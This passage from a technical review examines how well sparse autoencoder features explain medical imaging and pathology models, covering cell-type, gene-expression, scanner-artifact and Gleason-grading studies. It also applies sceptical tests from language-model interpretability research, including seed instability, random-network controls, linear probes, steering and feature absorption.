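Plasma cells are immune cells that make antibodies. Feature 1736, which tracked them, had a correlation below 0.1 with each of the other four cell types. The tiles that activated it most strongly showed the off-center nuclei and pale blue surroundings typical of plasma cells. In PLUTO's original embedding, the single number that best tracked plasma cells had a correlation of only 0.29 with them, and it also rose with lymphocytes and macrophages.

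Le and colleagues measured this difference with the same kind of entropy score that MedSAE used for chest X-ray labels. The scores correspond to an effective number of cell types of about 2.6 for feature 1736 and 4.5 for the original embedding number, out of a possible five. The SAE therefore separated plasma cells much better than any single position in the embedding did. The researchers didn't compare it with a linear probe, which would have been a harder test because a probe can combine all 384 numbers in the embedding.

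The results are much weaker for cancer cells and fibroblasts. Cancer cells look different from one organ to another, so several features may each respond to some of them. PathExplore's mistakes also affect every correlation. If it confuses plasma cells with other dark, round cells, a feature that makes the same mistake will look more accurate than it is.

The researchers repeated the procedure with an encoder of the same design trained on ordinary photographs. None of its SAE features followed the cell counts closely, so the correlations seem to need an encoder trained on tissue. In PLUTO, features from the first six layers mostly followed color and brightness, and a distinct plasma-cell feature appeared only at layer 10 of 12. In earlier layers, the feature that best matched plasma cells matched lymphocytes even better, perhaps because both have dark nuclei.

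Feature 1736 also correlated with plasma cells on slides of melanoma and head and neck cancer from a second public collection, without retraining. This is good evidence that the correlation holds on tissue from other sources. However, the researchers left experiments on changing features for future work, so it is unknown whether any diagnosis made with PLUTO depends on feature 1736. *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, a 2025 follow-up, reports the same main findings but adds that SAE features are still not completely monosemantic.

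In *Histoscope*, Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK SAE on embeddings of bowel tissue and showed panels of images to two blinded pathologists. The pathologists judged 82% of the panels monosemantic, including all 50 that the software had labeled monosemantic. This supports the view that many features have a recognizable meaning, at least on the images in the panels, but it doesn't test whether someone could use that meaning to predict where else a feature is active.

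### Comparing features with gene activity

The weakness of counting cells by their appearance is that the counting model and the encoder both use only the stained image. Gene activity provides separate evidence. The Xenium method records the positions of individual RNA transcripts, the copies cells make of active genes, in the same slice of tissue that the laboratory stains.

*A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) used such measurements to test SAE features from 11 encoders, of which eight were pathology models and three were general image models. The test data consisted of 112,056 tiles from 27 tissue sections covering 13 organs.

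They defined 52 "cell identities" by marker genes that earlier studies had linked to each kind of cell. For plasma cells, these include MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1. A gene's score in a tile compares the number of transcripts with the number expected:

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{count} + 0.5}{\text{expected} + 0.5}$$

The researchers averaged this over the marker genes and replaced negative averages with zero. With three markers and one expected transcript of each, a tile with seven transcripts of each scores 2.3. If one marker is missing, the score falls to 1.0, so a tile needs all the markers to score highly.

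They then trained an SAE on each encoder, without using any gene data. Because larger embeddings get larger dictionaries, and so more chances of a lucky match, the researchers combined the features into 3,000 groups for every encoder. For each cell identity, they looked for the group that best followed it without also following others. The score of group g for identity s is

$$Q(g,s) = \rho(g,s) - 3\,U(g,s)$$

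where ρ is the correlation between the group's activity and the gene-based map. U is a penalty for unexpected correlations with other identities.

For example, suppose a group has a correlation of 0.6 with plasma cells, and the maps of plasma cells and B cells have a correlation of 0.5. A group that followed only plasma cells would have a correlation of about 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 with B cells. If its actual correlation with B cells is 0.4, the excess is 0.1. If three other identities have no excess, U is the root mean square of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, which is 0.05. The score is then 0.6 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.45.

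Every pathology model had a higher average score (0.299 to 0.371) than every general model (0.214 to 0.232). The difference was largest for the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, where the average correlation was 0.57 for pathology models and 0.09 for general ones.

However, the two kinds of model differed by at most 0.05 for 14 of the 52 identities. General models followed T cells, fat cells and ovarian cancer cells about as well as pathology models did. Le and colleagues' conclusion that biological features are unique to a pathology model is therefore too broad. It may have depended on their choice of cell types or on the older general model they used for comparison.

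No encoder had a group that tracked mast cells or one type of natural killer cell. Correlations for these cells averaged only 0.02 to 0.04 in pathology models. The cells may be too small and scattered to affect the embedding of a tile 120 micrometers wide. SAE features from these models therefore probably can't show whether a prediction depends on mast cells.

A supervised probe followed the identities more closely than the feature groups did. On the 27 identities found in at least two sections, its average correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.54 across the encoders, compared with 0.21 to 0.37 for the groups. The groups scored lower even though they had an advantage, because the researchers chose the best of 3,000 on the same tiles they used for scoring but tested the probe on sections it hadn't seen. The two methods ranked the encoders similarly, so the groups are useful for comparing models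 even though they are worse at locating cells.

The remaining 25 identities appeared in only one section each. The feature groups may track them well there, but this isn't evidence about other patients. Vilars and colleagues also made no predictions from the features, so their benchmark tests whether the features correlate with biology, not whether a diagnosis depends on it.

### Scanner differences

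The same slide can look different on two scanners, and laboratories differ in how thickly they cut the tissue and how long they stain it. A model may respond to these differences instead of the disease, much as a chest X-ray model may respond to a drain.

Le and colleagues used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, to compare images from one scanner type, the GT450, with images from all others. In PLUTO's last layer, Cohen's d was close to zero for the five features that best followed the cell types. They concluded that PLUTO had become robust to the scanner.

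That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which covers only five of 3,072 features, all chosen because they tracked cells. Other features in the same SAE responded to blur, marker ink and leftover brown stain. For 47% of features, the 100 tiles that activated the feature most all had antibody stains rather than H&E, and for another 12% they all had H&E. The embedding therefore still contains information about how the laboratory prepared the slide, which a classifier could use.

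In Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, the aim was to find such features and remove them.

The images came from prostate cancer patients at a hospital in Hamburg, and the task was to use tissue removed during surgery to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

The method has three steps:

1. Train an SAE with 3,840 features on embeddings of images from two scanners, called ScanA and ScanB. There were 8,141 matched pairs showing the same tissue.
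2. Train a linear classifier to tell the scanners apart from the SAE features. Since both images in a pair show the same tissue, the classifier has to use differences between the scanners.
3. Rank the features by their weight in that classifier, set the highest-ranked ones to zero, and train a relapse classifier on the rest, using only ScanA images.

Witte and colleagues tested the relapse classifier on both scanners and on four sets with other changes in preparation or scanning, which neither the SAE nor the classifiers had seen. The table shows AUROC:

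| Test images | Original embedding | All SAE features | 256 removed | 3,500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanA | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| ScanB | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| ScanA.spot | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| ScanA.thin | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| ScanA.thick | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| ScanA.long | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| Average of the last four | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

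On the two familiar scanners, using an SAE and removing 256 of its features raised the average AUROC by about 0.012 over the original embedding. Removing the features accounted for only 0.0025 of that gain. On the four unfamiliar sets, removing 256 features left the average slightly below the original embedding's, while removing 3,500 raised it by 0.0075.

The loss was on ScanA.thin, where AUROC fell from 0.605 to 0.586 even with the best SAE version. A hospital that cuts thinner sections might do better with the original embedding. The best number of features to remove also differed between familiar and unfamiliar images, so a hospital would probably need its own patients' outcomes to choose that number.

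It is also doubtful that the larger gain came from removing scanner information. Features with high positive weights indicate ScanB, and those with large negative weights indicate ScanA. If the researchers removed 3,500 features starting with the highest weights, as they describe, the remaining 340 were those most strongly associated with ScanA. The four unfamiliar sets all seem, from their names, to be variants of ScanA, so keeping features tied to that scanner could have helped. The classifier may also have been less likely to fit accidental patterns because it had only 340 inputs. Removing 3,500 random features and measuring relapse prediction would test this, but the main results don't include that comparison.

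The researchers did use random removal as a control for the embeddings themselves. They compared how often an image's 20 nearest neighbors shared its relapse label with how often they shared its scanner or preparation. Removing features in order of weight shifted the balance toward the relapse label, while removing the same number at random had little effect until about 1,000 features were gone. The ranking by weight therefore finds features related to image acquisition.

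The study tests changes in scanning and preparation, but all the images came from one hospital's archive, so it doesn't test whether the features work at a second hospital. It also can't show that the original relapse classifier depended on the scanner features, because the researchers removed those features and then trained a new classifier. To test that, they would need to delete the features from a classifier that was already trained.

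### Naming features for prostate cancer grades

Gleason grading describes how far the glands in a prostate cancer have lost their normal structure. In pattern 3, the glands are still well formed. Pattern 4 includes fused glands and cribriform glands, which have holes like a sieve. In pattern 5, the cancer cells form cords, solid groups, or areas with dead centers (comedonecrosis). The most extensive pattern and the highest pattern in a biopsy determine its Grade Group, from 1 to 5. Pathologists often disagree about which of two neighboring patterns is present.

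In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) built a grading system with named SAE features. They first trained a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 features on embeddings of 4,048 biopsy slides from a Dutch center, produced by the pathology model UNI2-h. Each embedding covers a square of tissue about 32 micrometers wide and activates an average of 48 features.

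They then continued training the SAE with labels. Three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform glands on each of 812 small round tissue samples (cores). The system learned to use the SAE features to predict what fraction of the pathologists had marked each structure at each point. It also learned switches that determined which features it could use for each structure, with a penalty for every open switch. If a feature's switch for cribriform glands was open at the end of training, the feature received that name.

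Experts' outlines provided the names for 69 features, which avoids the problem of a language model guessing from a few examples. But the labels also changed the features, so the study can't show that an SAE would find these structures without labels.

To check the names, the researchers made a map for each structure by adding up the strengths of its features. They compared each map with the areas that at least two of three pathologists had marked. For this test, they trained the features without any cores from the same group of pathologists. The last column counts the features that followed the structure they were named for more closely than any other.

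| Structure | Pattern | Features | AUROC | Most specific to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 3 | 16 | 0.921 | 16 |
| Cribriform glands | 4 | 24 | 0.899 | 20 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 4 | 17 | 0.759 | 10 |
| Cords | 5 | 15 | 0.949 | 14 |
| Solid groups | 5 | 12 | 0.943 | 3 |
| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 5 | 0.719 | 1 |

The map for solid groups is accurate, but nine of its 12 features match another structure better. Most of them also belong to the set for cords, because the two structures often occur together in the outlines. A doctor could trust the map to find pattern 5 cancer, but not to tell solid groups from cords. The names for well-formed glands, cribriform glands and cords are more specific.

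### Gleason features on other hospitals' slides

The researchers tested the cribriform map on biopsies from another hospital, without retraining. Its AUROC was 0.849 on all test patches and 0.789 on only the patches with pattern 4 cancer, where it had to separate cribriform glands from similar structures. A network trained directly on the original embeddings with the same outlines scored 0.822 and 0.746. The named features therefore worked at least about as well as a standard network, but with only 21 patients, the 95% interval for the harder test was wide, from 0.629 to 0.963.

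Cribriform glands are the only structure with this kind of test at another hospital. The map for pattern 5 also did well on 101 new cores from a separate dataset, with AUROCs of 0.846 to 0.919 against six pathologists. However, the collection with the outlines includes another 143 cores from that dataset, so the new cores come from a source the system had probably already seen.

The system's final grades were also tested on a third dataset of 339 biopsies, each scanned on three machines. Agreement was measured by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which counts large disagreements more heavily. On Leica scans, the system's kappa with three pathologists was 0.746 to 0.804, close to the 0.751 to 0.836 among the pathologists. On Hamamatsu scans, the system's kappa fell to between 0.634 and 0.729.

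The named features' share of total activation in cancerous tissue also fell, from 0.38 on the Leica scans to 0.31 on the Hamamatsu scans. Zafeiriou and colleagues suggest that the loss arises before the SAE, because reconstruction remained good and a network without an SAE also lost accuracy. They may be right, but good reconstruction is weak evidence, as the untrained network in the CT and MRI study showed. Structures in this dataset weren't outlined, so we can't use it to check which features no longer match their names.

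On the Dutch test slides, a grading network using SAE features overlapped slightly less with the reference labels than one using the original embeddings (0.728 versus 0.742 on a scale from 0 to 1). At the other hospital, the SAE version scored higher by 0.035 for pattern 4 and 0.068 for pattern 5. The researchers attribute this to a more robust representation. But the SAE had also learned from the pathologists' outlines on 812 cores, which the other network never received, so the extra labels could explain the improvement.

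### Deleting the named features

The grading network receives all 2,048 features, so it could ignore the 69 with names. To find out, the researchers set the named features for each pattern to zero and counted how many areas the trained network still assigned to that pattern. They compared this with deleting 20 random sets of unnamed features, matched for number and for how often they were active. These are the results on 100 test slides:

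| Pattern | Features deleted | Change in areas assigned | Range for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

This is much stronger evidence of dependence than the mammography study provided, because deleting random sets of equally common features didn't have the same effect. Deleting the features for well-formed glands also increased the area assigned to pattern 4 by 52%, apparently because the network moved many areas to a higher grade without evidence of pattern 3. About half of the pattern 4 areas remained after the named features for that pattern were deleted, so the network also uses unnamed features to identify it.

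The random control could be stricter. A feature that is active only in connective tissue can't have much effect on how the network grades cancer, even if it is active as often as a cribriform feature. The named features also account for about 42% of all activation in cancerous tissue. Random sets matched for activation strength in cancerous tissue would be a fairer comparison, though they seem unlikely to produce a 98% drop.

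The dependence also applies to a system whose features were trained to represent Gleason structures. An SAE added to an existing grading model and trained without labels for those structures might give a much less clear result.

### Changing the tissue across a slide

Another way to test dependence is to change the tissue in the image and see whether the prediction changes, which is called a counterfactual explanation. Abdulaal and colleagues redrew chest X-rays in a similar way, but their encoder made no diagnosis. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) put the redrawn images back through the classifier being explained.

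The classifiers give each tile an attention weight and use the weighted average of the tile embeddings to make a prediction for the slide. A map of these weights shows where the important tiles are, but not why they matter. This is a particular problem when the relevant tissue covers most of the slide.

Qin and colleagues trained an SAE with 12,288 features on 141 million tiles from 10,484 TCGA slides. To make normal bowel tissue look cancerous, for example, they selected the feature whose attention-weighted strength increased most from normal slides to cancer slides. They averaged the full feature vectors of the ten tiles that activated it most to make a prototype. They then moved a tile's features 90% of the way to this prototype, decoded them, and mixed 10% of the result with 90% of the original embedding. A diffusion model redrew the tile from the new embedding.

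Because the decoder is linear apart from a constant offset, the whole calculation reduces to

$$x' = 0.90\,x + 0.01\,\hat{x} + 0.09\,\bar{x}_{10}$$

where x is the original embedding, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and x̄₁₀ is the average reconstruction of the ten example tiles. Apart from reconstruction error, the method moves the embedding 9% of the way toward the average of ten real tiles. Researchers could do that without an SAE, whose main contribution is to choose the tiles.

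The ten tiles share many features besides the selected one. When Qin and colleagues changed only the selected feature, the resulting images often contained artifacts or unintended changes. Their main results therefore show how a classifier responds to a general change in tissue appearance, but not that it depends on one SAE feature.

They tested nine kinds of change on 134 slides, starting with the tiles that had the highest attention weights. For bowel cancer, the predicted probability approached 1 after they changed about 6% of the tissue. For a change from Gleason pattern 4 to pattern 5, it exceeded 0.9 after about 1%. For a change from negative to positive for human papillomavirus (HPV) in head and neck cancer, it reached only about 0.7, even after they changed every tile.

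This difference may arise because the HPV classifier relies on something the redrawn tissue lacks, or because the selected tiles are poor examples of HPV-positive cancer. Adding tiles that follow a different feature, or real HPV-positive tiles, could help distinguish between these explanations.

Redrawing an image can affect a classifier even without steering. In one kidney region, though, the predicted probability of cancer stayed at about 0.02 when the image was redrawn with zero steering strength and rose to 0.999 at 40%, so redrawing alone didn't cause the increase. The researchers also found that changing high-attention tiles worked at least as well as changing random ones for all nine kinds of change. They don't report a comparison with an unrelated prototype, which would show whether the effect was specific to the intended tissue.

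Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases without knowing which method had produced each image, with two pathologists per case. In 55 of 60 assessments, they rated SCALE's image as more plausible than both alternatives, which were simpler versions of the method. One alternative changed a single SAE feature, and the other redrew each area separately, which left visible seams. The comparison didn't test whether pathologists could distinguish SCALE's images from real tissue.

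In 58 of 60 assessments, the pathologists also chose the redrawn image over the original as the better match for the intended class. Encouragingly, the changes were recognizable to experts as well as to the classifier. However, the original came from the opposite class, so even a crude change in the right direction could make the redrawn image the better match.

The researchers trained the SAE and classifiers on TCGA slides and tested them on TCGA slides from different patients. The study therefore doesn't show whether the same features would produce the same changes on slides from outside TCGA.

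In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) explain slide classifiers in words instead of redrawn tissue. They express the evidence for a prediction using a few concepts from a general bank of tissue descriptions. On their benchmark, this method recovered much of the tissue structure already known to be relevant, while spreading the evidence across all the concepts did no better than chance. They recommend treating the explanations as hypotheses for experts to check.

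## Sceptical tests from language models applied to the medical cases

By early 2025, researchers were publishing less encouraging results about SAEs in language models. Some found that the features depended partly on chance, or that even a model with random weights produced features that could be given good names. Others found that simpler methods performed better on the same tasks. Few medical studies have run these tests, although most would require few resources.

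### Different seeds, different features

An SAE starts with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If SAEs recovered the features a model uses, changing the seed should leave the features mostly the same.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They paired each of the 32,768 features in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing pairs to maximise the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In these SAEs, 42% of features met this standard, compared with 30% in SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B.

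Across nine SAEs trained with different random seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its name had a detection score of 0.865, but the feature it was paired with in a second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses features that a person would find useful. Rarely active features were the least likely to reappear. Larger dictionaries reduced the overlap between SAEs, and longer training increased it.

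Bricken and colleagues' median correlation of 0.72 between two language models doesn't contradict this. They compared when features were active, not the features' weights, and allowed several features to share the same closest match. They also used an L1 penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than TopK.

None of the main medical studies reports this comparison. If 30% to 42% of MedSAE's features recurred, a second run would reproduce six to nine of its 21 usable names, although MedSAE's L1 penalty might make the real number higher. In an audit, a missing drain feature could mean that the model ignores drains or just that this seed didn't produce one. Abdulaal and colleagues estimated that SAE-Rad cost $3.25 to train, so ten more seeds would have cost about $33.

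### Good names for features of random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). Another language model named 100 features from each SAE. It then read text with some words marked and judged from each name whether the feature was active on those words.

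In the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in small models, which fits what Bricken and colleagues found by shuffling the weights of a one-layer model.

Features from a random network can score well on naming because the network still represents the same word similarly each time. An SAE can then learn a feature for the word "fracture", which is easy to name and test. The random models' features tended to respond to only one or a few words, and didn't become more abstract in later layers as the trained model's did. So a high naming score can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

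*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes the reverse experiment, in which the language model was normal but parts of the SAE stayed random or nearly random. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability (normal SAEs scored 0.90), 0.69 for detecting concepts (normal 0.72) and 0.73 for editing specific facts (normal 0.72).

One of the restrictions, however, still left plenty of room for learning. It kept each feature's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction, which allows a learned component of up to 0.6 perpendicular to that start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, the main model tested, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

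In medicine, Wesp and colleagues ran the most thorough version of this control, on CT and MRI. They did not run it for their naming test, the kind of test in which Heap and colleagues found the problem. Le and colleagues ran a weaker version, a comparison with an encoder trained on ordinary photographs.

The random-weights control matters most for MAIRA-2, because its SAE learned almost entirely from text. A feature named "surgical clips" could score well by responding only to those words in the report, and a version of MAIRA-2 with random weights might also produce such a feature.

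### Linear probes

If SAE features correspond to real concepts, they should make good inputs for a classifier, especially when there are few labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They compared these with other methods, including ordinary linear probes and small neural networks trained on the full embedding.

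The researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the result on test data. They did this rather than count how often an SAE came first, because when many SAEs are tried, one is likely to win by luck. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

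They then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples or making one answer rare. SAE probes still gave no improvement on average. In direct comparisons, SAE probes also did no better than logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were wrong, and often did worse on new kinds of text, such as translations. SAE features helped reveal misleading patterns and labeling errors in the datasets, but simple methods found similar problems.

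The medical results are mostly similar to those from language models. Supervised probes did better than SAE features on tissue slides and on CT and MRI slices. On the CT and MRI slices, the best SAE for DINOv3 kept 93.0% of the full embedding's AUROC. In brain MRI, SAE features did only slightly better than principal components. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues detected findings on chest CT without an SAE.

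The studies of SAE-Rad, MedSAE and MAIRA-2 don't compare their features with a linear probe on the same findings.

A genomics test suggests what might happen when a hospital adopts a published feature. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, has an SAE feature associated with prophages, which are viral genes inserted into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, reports that this feature identified them cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. It scored 0.636 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a supervised classifier using the same model. The feature was useful, but a few good examples would have made it look better than it was.

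### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two Gemma models mention a given concept. The 500 concepts came from the published names of SAE features, so each had a feature that was supposed to represent it. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a response with any rating of 0 scored 0 overall.

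The benchmark also measured how well each method detected the concept in text:

| Method | Steering score | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference between average embeddings | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its name | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
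| Word counts | Not applicable | 0.914 |

Using labeled examples instead of names to choose the feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the trouble with detection therefore came from relying on names, since the SAE often had a better feature available. But the feature chosen this way detected the concept only slightly better than counting words did, and it was no better for steering. A feature can detect a concept well without controlling it well, as also happened with the scoliosis feature in MAIRA-2.

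No medical study appears to have compared SAE features, prompts, fine-tuning and average differences on the same set of findings. Bouzid and colleagues steered MAIRA-2 only with SAE features, and Farina and colleagues used average differences but no SAE. For the steering method of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, the natural comparison would be a prompt telling the model to mention findings it might otherwise omit. Such a prompt might also recover missed findings but produce more false ones, without an SAE.

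### Splitting and absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied how SAEs divide up concepts by using a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. Some features split harmlessly. For example, one SAE had separate features for words starting with "L" and "l", and someone who found both could still use them.

Absorption is harder to notice. In one SAE, feature 6510 seemed to respond to words starting with "S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short", where feature 1085 activated instead. Feature 1085's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied roughly the same information. Deleting feature 1085 greatly affected the model's ability to identify the first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts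 with S" part of its direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They also proved, for a simple case, that when one concept always accompanies another, absorption lowers the training loss because the SAE can use one feature instead of two.

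Many medical findings are special cases of other findings. For example, every tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air compresses the heart and lungs, is also a pneumothorax. If an SAE learned a feature for each, the general feature might not activate on the tension cases. Someone who checked only the images that activated it most strongly would see only correctly identified pneumothoraces, and would not see that the feature missed the most dangerous ones. Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on SAE features for high-stakes classification for this reason.

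Medical studies have found plenty of splitting. The study of concept fragmentation in chest X-rays measured it directly, and the feature lists for MedSAE and MAIRA-2 contain near-duplicates. None of the main studies reports a test for absorption, though several used Matryoshka SAEs, which should reduce it. (In MAIRA-2's case, the reversed group sizes may have weakened this protection.)

A test would need only labels and a linear probe. Researchers could collect the images in which the probe correctly detects a pneumothorax but the pneumothorax feature does not activate, then check whether most of them show the same subtype.

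### Replies and the state of research in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. When they selected and labeled the features with a supervised method, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's LoRA result. That is a large improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison. The method also requires labels, and part of the appeal of SAEs was finding usable concepts without them.

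*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), who developed a stable kind of dictionary for large vision models. Most medical SAEs also work on image encoders, so this design would be reasonable to try. Instability remains a problem, however. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that similar functional behavior doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

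The companies themselves have also become more cautious about SAEs. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give SAE research lower priority, after finding that SAE features did worse than linear probes at recognizing harmful requests. Google has still released new SAEs, including the Gemma Scope 2 collection, and *PSF-Med* used one of these to study MedGemma. That SAE left only 0.54% of the variance unexplained with about 77 features active per token. But Google trained it on a general Gemma model, so we can't tell from this figure whether it has features for uncommon medical findings.

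Another reply is to accept most of the negative results but limit what they mean. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also cites Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), whose title recommends using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. This fits the evidence fairly well, because AxBench and the probing tasks both start with a concept that is already named, which gives supervised methods an advantage. An SAE can suggest a concept that nobody thought to label, which a researcher can then test with a simpler method. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise say that their results don't rule out other uses of SAEs.

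Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up a model's embeddings, not as a complete list of what the model uses. A doctor can work with an incomplete list, as long as nobody takes a missing feature as proof that the model doesn't use that information.

### The medical cases compared

The table below compares the main medical cases on the five tests of transfer. "Not tested" means the study's main results don't include that test. "Training target" means the researchers trained the SAE to reconstruct embeddings but based their main conclusions on other measures.

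| Study | Rebuilds the embedding | Names predict activity | Changes have specific effects | Recurs across runs and sites | Helps with a clinical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulaal and colleagues, chest X-ray reports | 84.3% of variance | Not tested | Two examples in redrawn images | Not tested | Reports scored below fine-tuned models |
| Renzulli and colleagues, chest X-rays | 98% of variance | 21 names at 70% to 82% accuracy | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
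| Fel and colleagues, chest drains | Training target | Not tested | Not tested on a fixed classifier | Not tested | Less reliance on drains in a small test |
| Bouzid and colleagues, MAIRA-2 | Better with a larger dictionary | 1.8% of features above F1 0.75 | Mostly unintended changes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Nakka, mammograms | AUROC fell by less than 2% | Weak match to marked lesions | Group deletion, no random control | Not tested | Not tested |
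| Ghosh and colleagues, breast cancer risk | Mass AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.77 | A few examples | Effects on risk score, no random control | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wesp and colleagues, CT and MRI | Up to 94.1% of variance | Not tested on new images | Not tested | Sites: classification at three new institutions. Runs: not tested | Below a linear probe |
| Nerrise and colleagues, brain MRI | Training target | Not tested | Not tested | Sites: similar correlations in a second study. Runs: not tested | Barely above principal components |
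| Le and colleagues, cell types | Training target | Correlations with cell counts up to 0.70 | Not tested | Sites: one feature held up in a second collection. Runs: not tested | Not tested |
| Witte and colleagues, scanner differences | Training target | Not tested | Not tested on a fixed classifier | Sites: one hospital only. Runs: not tested | Very small gain in predicting relapse |
| Zafeiriou and colleagues, Gleason grades | Good on several scanners | AUROC 0.72 to 0.95 for marked structures | Large effects, with random controls | Sites: one structure at a second hospital. Runs: not tested | Mixed against the original embedding |

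The Gleason study has the strongest results in the table, but pathologists' outlines helped train its features. It shows that SAE features can support a medical model when experts supply labels, but it is weaker evidence of what an SAE finds without them. SAEs trained without labels do best on reconstruction, which depends less than the other tests on whether the features are meaningful.

### Rare findings

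Both the seed results and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggest that SAEs are least reliable for rare concepts. In the latter, researchers tested SAEs on artificial embeddings built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

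Given the frequencies in that experiment, the most common 8% of features were those active on more than about 3% of inputs, and the most common 43% were those active on more than about 0.1%. These thresholds won't transfer directly to medical images, where the size of a finding matters too. But many serious findings appear in well under 3% of examinations.

Medical imaging datasets also contain many images of the same patient. In the most specific group of features that Wesp and colleagues trained on DINOv3, the median feature was active on 152 images. All 152 could come from a single scan, so the feature might represent a rare condition or just one person's anatomy.

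Enlarging the dictionary is an inefficient way to capture rare concepts. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) note in *Decoding Dark Matter* that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary of about a billion features. They instead continued training a general SAE on a chosen subject. For physics, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens to find 13.9 million related tokens in a general collection of web text. The resulting SAE represented more of the rare words in physics papers than one that continued training on the whole collection.

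They also tried a training loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed inputs:

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

Here L_i is the ordinary loss on input i, N is the number of inputs, and a larger t puts more emphasis on the inputs with the highest loss. Suppose 99 X-rays have a loss of 1 and one X-ray with a rare finding has a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 1.04, so reconstructing the rare finding as well as the others would reduce it by only 0.04. With t = 2, the new loss would fall from 2.71 to 1, so training pushes the SAE much harder to learn the rare finding.

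To test whether specialized SAEs were useful, researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies of only male professors and female nurses. Deleting gender-related features from the SAEs increased accuracy for the worst-performing group by 12.5%. The setup closely resembles Fel and colleagues' drain experiment and has the same weakness, because the researchers chose which features to delete using data without the misleading link between gender and profession.

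These experiments used only language models. In radiology, a researcher could search reports for a rare finding and continue training an SAE on the matching images. This wouldn't help with unknown findings, because the researcher has to know what to search for. A loss that emphasizes badly reconstructed images could also waste features on blurred or badly positioned X-rays. And if an archive contains only 20 cases of a disease, no change to the loss will let the SAE separate the disease from those patients' irrelevant characteristics.

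### Names that no radiologist has checked

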